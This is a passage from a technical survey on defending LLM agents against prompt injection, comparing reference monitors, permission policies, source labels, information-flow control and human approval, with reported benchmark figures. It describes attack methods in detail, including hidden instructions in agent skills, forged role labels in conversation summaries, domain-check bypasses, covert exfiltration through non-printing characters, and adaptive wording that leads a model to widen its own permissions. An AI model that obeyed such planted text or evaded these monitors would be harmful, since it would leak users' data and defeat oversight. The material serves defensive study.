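A defense can judge everything that follows against the user's request, because the request exists before the agent has read any external content. This works only if the user wrote the request, not if an attacker's link filled it in or the user pasted a supplier's email into the chat.

An honest request can still be vague. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) warns that a misunderstanding between user and agent can cause harm even without an attacker. *Agent-Sentry* excludes requests such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices. The request also determines what counts as an attack. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a document tells the reader to send the completed report to an address. If the user wants a summary, the agent should report that instruction without following it, but if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it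 is a legitimate command.

Even a precise request rarely contains everything the agent needs. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book a restaurant table using login details stored in a local file. A defense that trusts only the request can't verify the email address and password from the file, so it blocks the booking. Zhang and Lu also used AgentDyn, a set of 60 open-ended tasks in which outside content often includes instructions the agent has to follow. CaMeL, which derives its policies mainly from the user's request, completed none of the tasks.

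ATrust starts with the request as trusted context and gradually adds to it. A small model divides each tool result into passages and keeps those related to the task, then uses them to help judge the next result. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDyn, this reduced the attack success rate from 37.80% to 4.37%. But a relevant passage can come from someone with no authority over the decision. The buyer's false refund total is highly relevant to a refund dispute, so this kind of filter would probably let it through.

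### The developer's instructions and installed skills

A developer can put rules in the system prompt, for example that no email from outside the company counts as approval. An outsider who can only send email can't edit those rules. But many products now add text from other publishers to the developer's instructions. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* explains that an agent's system prompt includes the name and description of each installed skill from the start. The rest of the skill enters the context when the agent uses it.

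In the attack described earlier, that post's author added invisible instructions to OpenAI's security skill, which made Claude run a command. Chang and colleagues classify this as an attack from a trusted source because the user had accepted the skill. A defense that restricts only untrusted content would not have applied to it.

In the demonstration, the user had turned on automatic approval for shell commands, so the agent could run programs without asking first. When the author tried again on February 10, 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused, but the claude.ai website had no such protection for skills. The author also scanned two public collections of skills and found some invisible characters, mostly in ordinary emoji, but nothing that looked like hidden instructions.

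Software can reveal or remove invisible characters before anyone reviews a skill. It can also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved file and refuse any file that doesn't match. This guarantees that the agent loads the file the reviewer approved, but not that the reviewer noticed everything in it. The agent must not be able to approve new files. Embrace The Red notes that agents with permission to write files can create skills for themselves and for other agents, so an attack in one session could change the instructions for the next.

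### Tools that behave well until the last step

If a tool works as described, the defender can predict the effect of a call by reading the call. A defender can reasonably assume this of a mail tool that the company wrote and tested itself, but the assumption is less safe for a tool from an unknown publisher. Dehghantanha describes a malicious calculator that waits for particular prompts and then uses the agent's permissions to do harm.

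An agent might test whether a tool is safe by first using it on something harmless. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRUST-BENCH to test this approach, with 1,970 episodes in which a tool misbehaves only under hidden conditions, along with matching safe cases. The defender sees the results of three trial calls and then decides whether to allow a final call. The malicious tool has the same interface as a safe one and behaves plausibly during the trials. In one episode, a search tool becomes harmful only if the final call exports the results with cross-checking turned off and meets a few other conditions.

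The researchers score a defense on two kinds of error. If $a$ is the percentage of malicious calls it allows and $r$ is the percentage of harmless calls it rejects, the score is

$$G = \max(0,\; 100 - 2a - 1.5r)$$

A defense that allows everything or rejects everything scores zero. Language models not trained for the task did badly, as did simple rules for spotting suspicious prompts. The best of the trained scorers allowed 4.2% of malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of harmless ones, for a score of 84.2. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, its score fell to 56.9, which would correspond to error rates of about 12% each if the two were equal.

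The scorer looks for signs such as a tool returning an unexpected object. A more careful attacker could build a tool that leaves no such signs, and the scorer could then judge only by the final call's settings. Limiting a tool's permissions is more dependable than testing it. A malicious calculator without file or network access can't steal a contract, though it can still return wrong answers.

### Source labels

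A source label lets software restrict untrusted text without having to recognize an attack. Chang and colleagues stress that a trusted label records the system's policy, not whether the content is harmless. If a company labels all internal email as trusted, email from a dishonest employee gets that label too, and so does email from anyone who takes over an employee's account.

Giving a whole website one trust label is also risky. SPIDES tests attacks that arrive through users' posts on a trusted site and through frames that load material from another company. *Prismata* (2026) labels each part of a page separately. A web page is organized as a tree, in which a comments section might contain many individual comments. Software can work down from the top of the tree and use its structure to recognize the comments section before a model reads any comment, so the attacker's words can't influence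 the label. In a few page layouts, the structure doesn't identify such a section before the attacker's text appears, so that text can affect the label.

The company search index may not belong in the trusted base either. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) examines a reporting system in which three agents share an index and every document in it counts as trusted company knowledge. In its scenario, an attacker plants a false policy, one agent cites it as authoritative, and the final report breaks the company's real rules without any automated check raising an alarm. Investigators who read the log would probably blame the model, because they would see an agent producing forbidden output for no apparent reason.

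Correct labels can also be lost later. SNU CompSec's *DualView* addresses personal agents that save outside text in the user's environment and read it again later, when a simple labeling system might treat it as the user's own. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) found a related problem in coding agents that summarize long conversations to save space. Some of them first copy the conversation into plain text and label each message as coming from the user or a tool. A hostile file can contain a forged user label, so the summary may record the attacker's words as the user's. None of the four systems that kept each message's role in a separate field made this mistake.

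The remedy is to assign each label from the channel the text arrived through and keep it whenever software copies or combines the text. If an agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the label of $z$ is

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

where $\sqcup$ means that the result is untrusted if either input is. A summary of an outsider's email is therefore untrusted, however harmless it looks. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) adds a rule that repeated untrusted claims never become trusted by agreeing with one another. The forged records that Choi and colleagues planted could still fool a model, but they couldn't change a label assigned this way.

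*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory system that gives less weight to less trusted sources, using a false claim that a project had switched to a different database. The attack failed when the claim came from the web, but always succeeded when the claim came through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data. It failed again when the claim kept its original source label. This result shows what correct labels would achieve, but the paper leaves the general problem of tracking labels through every tool to future work. The system also gave a wrong answer when a low-trust source supplied a genuine correction.

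### Whether the framework checks authority

Developers often build agents with a framework, which is ready-made code for tasks such as passing the model's tool calls to the tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* reports a June 2026 audit of two general frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of Stripe's toolkit for giving agents access to payment functions. All three let the developer limit which tools the agent can use, but by default none checks whether the particular values in a call are authorized, which developers might expect a framework to do.

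Suppose an agent is allowed to change the account that receives a shop's income. A format check can reject text that isn't an account number, but it will accept the number of an attacker's real account. The researcher demonstrated this by giving LangChain a prepared tool call that named the attacker's account. LangChain carried it out on a simulated payment system, and a similar test succeeded with LlamaIndex. This was another confused deputy problem, since the software used the shop's authority without checking who had chosen the account.

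The demonstration used a fixed tool call, so it doesn't show how often a model would make such a call. In a separate test, attacks presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 leading models. A company that switches to a cheaper model may therefore have a greater need for a check that its framework doesn't make.

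The paper proposes ScopeGate, a check written in ordinary code and placed between the model and the tools. For each call, it verifies that the tool is on an approved list, that restricted values such as account numbers are approved, and that any payment is below a ceiling. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorized calls from an automated attacker that saw the reason for each refusal. An earlier version had allowed a payment whose amount was a special value meaning "not a number", because the comparison with the ceiling didn't catch it. Code in the trusted base can have bugs too, although developers can find and fix them.

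ScopeGate's lists must come from outside the model. If the model could add an account to the approved list, the planted text that changed the payment could also make the model approve it. The lists must also be specific enough. A $2,000 ceiling would allow the inflated refund of $1,074.99, so the developer would also need code that looks up the authorized amount for that order.

The audit covered particular versions of public code. Stripe's servers may run other checks, and developers can add their own to any of the frameworks. The team building version A should therefore assume that nothing checks the recipient of an email until they find or write the code that does.

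### Whether a person will catch a bad action

Many agents ask the user to approve risky actions, and Meta's Rule of Two relies on some form of supervision for agents like version A. The evidence on how well people do this is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't show carelessness. To test how people respond to dangerous requests, a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

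Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If people reviewing version A's actions did as well as the average tester, asking them for approval would reduce a 10% attack success rate to about 8.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most permission requests with auto mode, whose classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Many real users have stopped reviewing each action, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests turned off.

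Other studies support this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% said this. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much each person used agents. The sample isn't representative and the answers are self-reported, but nothing in the results suggests that warning people about the risks will be enough.

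Approval can also become a habit over weeks or months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied reviewers of code changes proposed by agents. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve. Growing trust could explain part of this, but the reviewers' comments suggested they were also making less effort. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may reflect fatigue or a need to keep working.

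Even a careful user sometimes can't make a good decision about whether to approve an agent's action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't show what the action would do. A request to run a setup script, for example, doesn't show what is in the script.

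People seem to review an agent's actions better when they have something meaningful to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject a plan simply because they would do the task differently. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without close review.

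Code can guarantee some features of the approval request. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), the software should show its own reason for asking before the model's explanation, because a dangerous command can come with a reassuring explanation. The software should also never answer the request for the user, and should cancel open requests when the user stops the agent. For version A, the software could take the recipient, attachment and message directly from the tool call, so the user sees what will actually be sent.

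Asking users for approval less often creates its own risks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that every method then used in products to reduce approval fatigue either trusted more actions automatically or relied on a correctly configured sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. A classifier like the one in auto mode also reduces requests, but it becomes part of the trusted base and makes mistakes. Version A could use fixed rules for routine mail and ask the user only about new recipients or confidential attachments. Those requests would be rarer and easier to judge, though none of these studies measured how many attacks this approach would stop.

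### How far can each assumption be secured?

In the table, "enforceable by code" means ordinary software can make the assumption true whatever the model outputs. "Checkable" means a person or program can look for violations but may miss some. "Only hoped for" means the defense needs another safeguard in case the assumption is false.

| Assumption | Rating | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
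| The user's request is honest | Only hoped for | Require a login and keep links from submitting requests, though neither stops a dishonest user or hostile text that the user pastes in |
| The user's request is specific | Checkable | Ask the user when several invoices, files or people match |
| The developer's instructions are intact | Enforceable by code | Load only files that match an approved copy |
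| The approved instructions and skills are harmless | Checkable | Reveal hidden characters and review the full text |
| Tools are faithfully built | Checkable | Inspect and test them, and limit their permissions in case the tests miss something |
| Source labels are right about where text came from | Enforceable by code, for channels the software can identify | Assign labels by channel and keep them through summaries, files and memory |
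| Text from a trusted source is true and harmless | Only hoped for | Compare important values with independent records |
| The framework checks authority before acting | Enforceable by code | Check every call's values against rules that the model can't change |
| A human approver will catch a bad action | Only hoped for | Ask rarely and show the action's real effects |
| The model behaves well after reading hostile text | Only hoped for | Keep such text away from the planning model, or check every action it proposes |

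## What can be guaranteed if the model is assumed to obey the attacker?

If nobody can promise that a model will behave well after reading hostile text, a designer can plan for the worst case by assuming that the model does whatever the attacker wants from the moment it reads the attacker's text. It can choose any tool, fill in any values, and try again after a refusal. This assumption is harsher than most real attacks, but it means the designer doesn't have to predict how a model will respond to wording that nobody has written yet. Whether an attack causes harm then depends only on which of the model's proposed actions the surrounding software carries out.

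A reference monitor is ordinary code outside the model that checks every proposed action and allows or blocks it by fixed rules. The idea dates from a 1972 study for the US Air Force. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) repeats the three requirements for such a monitor: every action must pass through it, attackers must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

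Let $P$ be the monitor's policy and $A(P)$ the set of tool calls it allows. A compromised model can do anything that some sequence of calls in $A(P)$ can do. Designers have to consider whole sequences because calls that are harmless individually can be harmful together. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is only allowed to find and move files. An attacker could have it find a sensitive file and move it to a public network drive.

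To compare the available mechanisms, suppose the user asks version A of the office assistant to summarize the week's mail about the budget and send the summary to their manager. The outsider has sent an email about the budget that includes an instruction to forward the merger contract to an outside address. The contract is attached to another message in the mailbox. The model obeys the instruction.

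### Checking each call

The simplest monitor has a list of permitted tools. For this request, the list would include the tools for searching, reading and sending mail, but not the one for editing files. The attack needs only the tools on the list, so the monitor does not stop it from sending the contract.

An argument check also examines the values in each call. For example, a developer might allow mail only to company addresses. If the check only looks for the company's domain somewhere in the recipient field, the attacker could add an outside address after a genuine one, or use a longer domain that contains the company's. A careful check separates the recipients and compares each one's complete domain with the company's.

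Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested monitors on 33 harmful calls. Many of the calls used tricks like these, while others used file paths that lead out of a permitted folder or added a second command to an allowed one. A list of tools let through 27 of the calls, simple argument checks let through 18, and careful argument checks let through 6.

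Even a perfect address check would let the attacker write to anyone in the company. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a planted email could make an assistant ask a coworker to approve a sensitive action or ignore a security alert. A permission tied to the user's task prevents this. For the budget request, the software would let A send one message, to the manager only. The strictest monitor in the study by Aljumaily and colleagues uses permissions like this and restricts where confidential data may go. It let through one of the 33 calls. The outsider can no longer get the contract but can still influence what the manager reads.

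### Letting a model write the rules

Writing separate permissions for every request would be impractical for a person, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write them and uses ordinary code to limit the damage if that model is fooled.

1. Before the agent reads any outside content, the model sees the user's request and the available tools, and writes rules. For the budget request, they might allow A to search and read mail, and to send mail if the recipient is the manager.
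2. Ordinary code checks each tool call against the rules. It blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error message, so the agent can continue with the task.
3. As the agent learns more, the model may propose new rules. It reads the results of tool calls to do this, so it may read the attacker's text.
4. A solver, a program that decides whether logical statements can be true together, compares the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. If $A(P') \subseteq A(P)$, the update adds no permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

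If the model that writes the rules also obeys the planted email, it will propose allowing mail to the outside address. The solver will find a call that the new rules allow and the old ones block, so the update will have to wait for approval. If the approver refuses, the contract stays in the mailbox. This check guarantees that the agent's permissions can't grow without approval, but not that the first set of rules is right or that the approver makes good decisions.

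On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of the rules, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The test imitated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the agent's permissions. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote rules more than it reflects the guarantee, because a model that obeyed the attacker could have granted any permission. The first set of rules alone, which the model writes before it sees any hostile text, reduced the rate to 2.5%. The rate was zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the rules and every expansion. Only 6% of rule updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have fairly little to check.

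*Agent-Sentry* learns limits on an agent's behavior from records of its earlier legitimate runs. It blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of ordinary runs. These results aren't a worst-case guarantee, because the defense relies on the agent to report where each value came from and on a second language model to judge cases the other checks can't settle. A compromised agent could report false sources, and an attacker might fool the second model.

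### Keeping the planner away from the mail

A designer can also have the model choose its actions before it reads any mail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call one such design plan-then-execute. For the budget request, the model would plan to search the mail, summarize the results and send the summary to the manager. The planted email can't add a step, but it can change any value that the plan leaves open. These values always include the text of the message, and they can include the recipient if the user didn't name one.

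The dual-LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between a planner that can call tools but never reads outside content and a quarantined model that reads the mail but has no tools. The quarantined model's summary goes into a variable, which the planner can refer to only by name, and ordinary code inserts the contents when the message goes out. Even if the quarantined model obeys the planted email, it can't send anything and has never seen the contract, so it can only write a misleading summary.

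The software can restrict the quarantined model's output further. Suppose an agent collects a month's invoices from a folder and sends them to the accounts department. The software can give each file to a separate quarantined model that can answer only yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. An attacker who controls one file could then get that file included in the message, but couldn't affect how the software treats any other file.

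Separation gives less protection if the task involves writing to the attacker. A user might ask A to answer a supplier's email using information from their recent mail. The quarantined model would need to read both the supplier's email and the private messages, and its output would go to the supplier. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the model could hide secrets in the reply as non-printing characters, which a person approving the message wouldn't see.

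### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL handles the supplier's case by tracking data as well as separating the models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call and these records, then allows or denies the call. If the supplier isn't permitted to read the user's recent mail, the policy can block a reply based on that mail. It would also block a legitimate reply based on that mail unless the user approved it.

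According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper reported that an agent with this protection completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Later tests with other tasks and policies found much lower completion rates.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a related system from Microsoft called FIDES. Its source labels record who may read each piece of data as well as whether it is trusted. If a text draws on both $x$ and $y$, its permitted readers are

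$$\text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

Suppose the user and the manager may read a budget email, while the user and the legal team may read a contract. Only the user may read text that draws on both, so FIDES would block the agent from sending it, even to the manager.

FIDES can enforce two rules. The agent may take an action with consequences only if the action doesn't depend on untrusted data, and it may send a message only if every recipient is permitted to read the contents. A developer can relax the first rule for particular fields. In the budget request, the body could then include a summary of untrusted mail, but the choice of tool and the recipient would still have to come from trusted text.

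In an ordinary agent, reading one email would make the whole context untrusted, and the first rule would then block the message to the manager. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables and having a quarantined model summarize it. The planner still sees any data that wouldn't change the label of its context, such as trusted dates and amounts.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on, after the researchers manually corrected the benchmark's scoring. However, the researchers had labeled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result therefore shows what FIDES can do with suitable labels, but a real company would have to choose its labels without knowing where the attacks will be.

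Averaged over the benchmark's four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without the rules and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with them. Its lead grew from 8 percentage points with GPT-4o to 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model, so some of the lost tasks were due to GPT-4o's difficulty working with variables.

The table compares the mechanisms on the budget request and two other goals the attacker might have, assuming that the developer's rules and labels are right.

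| Mechanism | Send the contract outside | Ask a colleague to ignore a security alert | Put a false figure in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Careful check for company addresses | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Permission to write only to the manager | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Progent, with expansions refused | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
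| Planner that never reads the mail | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
| FIDES, allowing untrusted text in the body | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
| FIDES, requiring every value to be trusted | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked, along with every honest summary of outside mail |

### A compromised model in simulation

Aljumaily and colleagues compared defenses in an environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools, including some for mail, files, a database and industrial equipment settings. They used ordinary code to check each run's effects against what the user had authorized.

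The study defined five attackers of increasing strength. The weakest plants a plain instruction, the second claims authority, and the third disguises the text. The fourth gets up to 25 attempts, remembers which calls the monitor blocked, and tries different versions. The fifth controls the model completely and tries every attack in the researchers' collection.

Most of the study is a simulation without a language model. The tasks, tools and monitors are working code, but a formula determines how likely the simulated model is to obey the attacker. The researchers rated the severity of each action on a scale of 0 to 10 and counted 8 or higher as severe. The ratings ranged from 3 for writing a file to 10 for leaking confidential data. The table shows the share of simulated runs or campaigns in which the attacker succeeded.

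| Simulated defense | Disguised attack, one attempt | Adaptive attacker | Compromised model | Compromised model, severe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Marked text and a detector | 7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 53% | 85% | 92% | 62% |
| Simple argument checks | 15% | 85% | 92% | 62% |
| Careful argument checks | 15% | 31% | 62% | 8% |
| Task-bound permissions | 4% | 8% | 23% | 0% |

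The adaptive attacker's 100% success against the detector follows from a formula based on the assumption that such defenses get weaker with every attempt. The formula doesn't affect the monitors' results against a compromised model, because that model always obeys the attacker. Those results depend on the monitors' code and the choice of tasks.

The attacks that still succeeded against task-bound permissions misused actions the user had authorized. One put false information in a report the agent was supposed to write, and another put a phishing link in a permitted email. The average severity across all runs was only 0.69 out of 10. However, the rating depends on the tool, not the content, so a false report scores 3 even if someone makes a dangerous decision because of it.

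The monitor also needs a complete set of rules. When each rule had an 80% chance of being present, average severity rose from 0.69 to 1.62, and at 60% it was 3.21.

### Human review and the approval cap

The same simulation tested human review. The imaginary reviewer catches a harmful request with probability

$$h = 0.9 \times \max(0.3,\; 1-0.3L) \times 0.93^k$$

where $L$ is the average number of harmless requests per task and $k$ is the number of earlier attempts and requests. The reviewer starts out catching at most 90% of harmful requests and gets worse with a heavier workload and repeated requests.

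Without a monitor, a compromised model could keep submitting requests until the reviewer approved a severe action, which happened in every run. It still succeeded in 92.6% of runs when the researchers assumed that the reviewer never tired. A reviewer who misses one harmful request in ten has about a 93% chance of missing at least one of 25 such requests.

The software can cap the number of approval requests in one run and automatically refuse the rest. The share of runs with a severe action fell from 100% without a cap to 73% with a cap of four, 37% with a cap of two and 17% with a cap of one. The cap of one also reduced the completion rate for benign tasks from 99.5% to 95.4%, because some ordinary tasks need more than one approval.

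These figures probably overstate how reliably people refuse dangerous actions. In Anthropic's test with Claude Code, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. Reviewers who refuse so rarely would usually approve a severe action at the first request, so a cap on the number of requests would prevent this only if it were zero.

Human review helped more behind a monitor, but only when it extended beyond severe actions. Requiring approval for severe actions added nothing to task-bound permissions, which already blocked them. When the software also requested approval for less severe actions after the agent had read untrusted content, the compromised model's success rate fell from 23% to 9%, with an average of 0.57 requests per ordinary task. This approach assumes that the reviewer can recognize a false report, which may require checking the facts independently.

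### Two real models

Aljumaily and colleagues then ran the same tasks and monitors with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model had 156 attacked runs per defense. The table shows how often the model proposed the attacker's call and how often the attacker reached the goal.

| Defense | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: succeeded | 7B: proposed | 7B: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
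| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Marked text and a detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| List of permitted tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Careful argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |

The task-bound monitor stopped nearly all of these attacks even though the models usually obeyed the attacker. All the successful attacks came from one of the 13 tasks, in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a status report. Each model ran each task 12 times, for a total of 156 runs per model. The attack on the status report succeeded in 2 of 12 runs with the smaller model and in all 12 with the larger one.

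The near-zero rates result partly from the study's design. The monitor's permissions matched the list of authorized actions used to judge success, so any attack outside that list was bound to fail. A company would have to work out the right permissions for each request and would sometimes get them wrong.

With the monitor, the larger model's benign task completion stayed at 99%. The smaller model's rose from 50% to 71%, because the monitor also blocked unauthorized actions the model took by mistake.

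The detector did better than the simulation had predicted. The researchers estimated that an attacker with ten attempts would succeed against it 38% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger one. But these attacks were fixed texts, and adaptive attackers have beaten many detectors. The tests of human review did not use a real model.

### Does a monitor withstand an attacker who adapts?

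Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested monitors and similar defenses mostly on static attacks. Such tests also made prompt defenses and detectors look strong until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. Clever wording doesn't affect code that compares an address with a list, so that code should be harder to beat. But attackers can still look for missing rules and bugs, or target a model that helps write the rules.

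In June 2026, they tested this last possibility by replicating Progent's evaluation with Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the writer of the rules. They paired eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings with all the attacks for that setting, and ran each combination three times. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already authorized, so that the model would add it to the rules.

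| Setting | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The office results don't show whether Progent works, since the model ignored those attacks even without a defense. With those results excluded, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from about 39% to 6%, and the adaptive attack succeeded about 4% of the time. The adaptive attack may have succeeded less often because its milder wording was also less likely to persuade the agent. Shi and colleagues had tried three adaptive attacks of their own, which raised the success rate only slightly.

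The defense also had greater drawbacks in the replication than in the original tests. The share of tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Narisetty and colleagues consider their result encouraging but far from conclusive, since they tested one defense with one handwritten attack on a weak model. They didn't try an attack that uses only permitted actions. In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already found weaknesses in several kinds of defense, including loose rules about tools and their inputs. An attack designed to exploit those rules succeeded up to four times as often as the standard attack against some of the systems they tested.

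### What no monitor settles

A monitor can verify that a message is going to the right person, but not that its contents are true. The false budget figure gets past every practical arrangement for version A because, as with task tampering, the user wanted the message sent. A developer can protect particular values by having code copy them from a trusted record, but a summary of outside mail has to include what outsiders wrote. Version S gives a monitor even less to check, because a false summary involves no tool call.

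Other tasks are difficult because their steps depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the data. Sending the manager a summary is data-independent if the planner handles the summary as a variable. An example of a data-dependent task is reading the mail and creating a calendar event only if someone has asked for a meeting. They classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 44% of its banking tasks as data-dependent. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of these by design.

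Shi and colleagues give an example in which the right answer depends on what the user meant. The user asks the agent to do everything in an email from Alice, including summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to a chat service, which requires new permissions. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would also require a new permission. Both requests arrive through tool results. The solver can identify each as an expansion of permissions, but someone still has to decide which one the user wanted.

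FIDES can allow some of these tasks by limiting how much untrusted text can influence the planner. In the meeting example, the quarantined model answers only yes or no to whether anyone has asked for a meeting. The planner uses that answer, at most one bit of information, to decide whether to create an event. The quarantined model then extracts the details into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planner reading it. An attacker can put a false meeting on the calendar but can't make the agent send mail.

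The agent's choices can also reveal information. If it opens one web page when a contract exists and another when it doesn't, someone who can see visits to those pages learns whether the contract exists, even though none of its text has left the system. FIDES tracks data that moves directly into a tool call, but doesn't prevent leaks through the choice or order of calls. Costa and colleagues say that preventing these leaks would mean blocking most publicly visible actions once the agent has read anything confidential. CaMeL has a similar weakness, and the CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks.

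For tasks with more than two possible outcomes, the quarantined model can choose from a fixed list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. A compromised model can pick any of them, so the developer should include only actions that would be acceptable if the attacker chose them.

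## Which mitigations are worth building for which system?

A team building version A of the office assistant could train the model, add a detector, write a monitor, track source labels and ask the user to approve risky actions. Few teams have time for all five, and each can stop the assistant from finishing ordinary work. With a specification like the ones for S and A, the team can choose among them in four steps.

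1. List every place where outsiders can write text that the system reads.
2. Remove the tools, data and outward channels that the task doesn't need.
3. Use ordinary code to limit the worst action that is still possible.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on making the remaining attacks succeed less often.

Removing and limiting come first because their effect doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. In the earlier example of a planted web page, 10,000 sessions read the text, 1% followed it and 20% of those had the necessary tool, which gave 20 harmful actions. A detector that cuts the 1% to 0.1% leaves two harmful actions. If an attacker then finds a wording that half the sessions follow, there are 1,000, whereas removing the tool prevents all of them whichever wording the attacker uses.

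David C relays a rule of thumb for step 2 from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't edit the user's files, so version A shouldn't be able to edit them after reading a stranger's email. Taken literally, the rule would also stop A from sending the manager a summary of outside mail, because a stranger can't send anything from the user's account. A company that wants this feature needs step 3, in which code lets A send one message to one recipient.

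For each mitigation, the team should ask which attacks it stops, which assumption it needs and how much ordinary work it costs.

| Mitigation | What it stops | What has to be true | Cost in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool or data source | Every attack that needs it | No other tool has the same effect | The tasks that need it |
| Showing output as plain text | Theft through images and links | The display code neutralizes every format | None, but users lose clickable links |
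| Permissions tied to the request | Extra actions and wrong recipients, even if the model obeys the attacker | The rules are complete and come from trusted text | Almost none if the rules fit the task |
| Tracking source labels | Untrusted data reaching a protected value or the wrong reader | The labels are right | Often large: FIDES finished 50% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an agent without such rules |
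| Training the model | Attackers who don't adapt much | New attacks resemble the training examples | One to seven percentage points in tests on one small model |
| Detectors | Attackers who use recognizable wording | The attacker can't practice against the detector | Genuine mail that contains instructions |
| Human approval | Rare actions that look wrong | The person reads the request and can judge it | The user's time |

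David C is especially wary of lists of banned phrases, since an attacker can reword a command in too many ways to list. He thinks logging is more useful, because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and a series of failed tool calls may reveal it before it works. For the office assistant, logging helps mainly against attempts on the real user. An employer can't see attacks that an outsider tests on their own account, though the company that runs the product might.

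### Nine ways in which attacks differ

A team buying a detector or monitor needs to know whether it works against the attacks in the team's own specification. Chang and colleagues propose a taxonomy for this purpose that describes an attack along nine dimensions, each with two categories. They included a dimension only if moving an attack from one category to the other changes what a defense has to observe or do.

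| Dimension | One category | The other category | A defense that may miss the other category |
|---|---|---|---|
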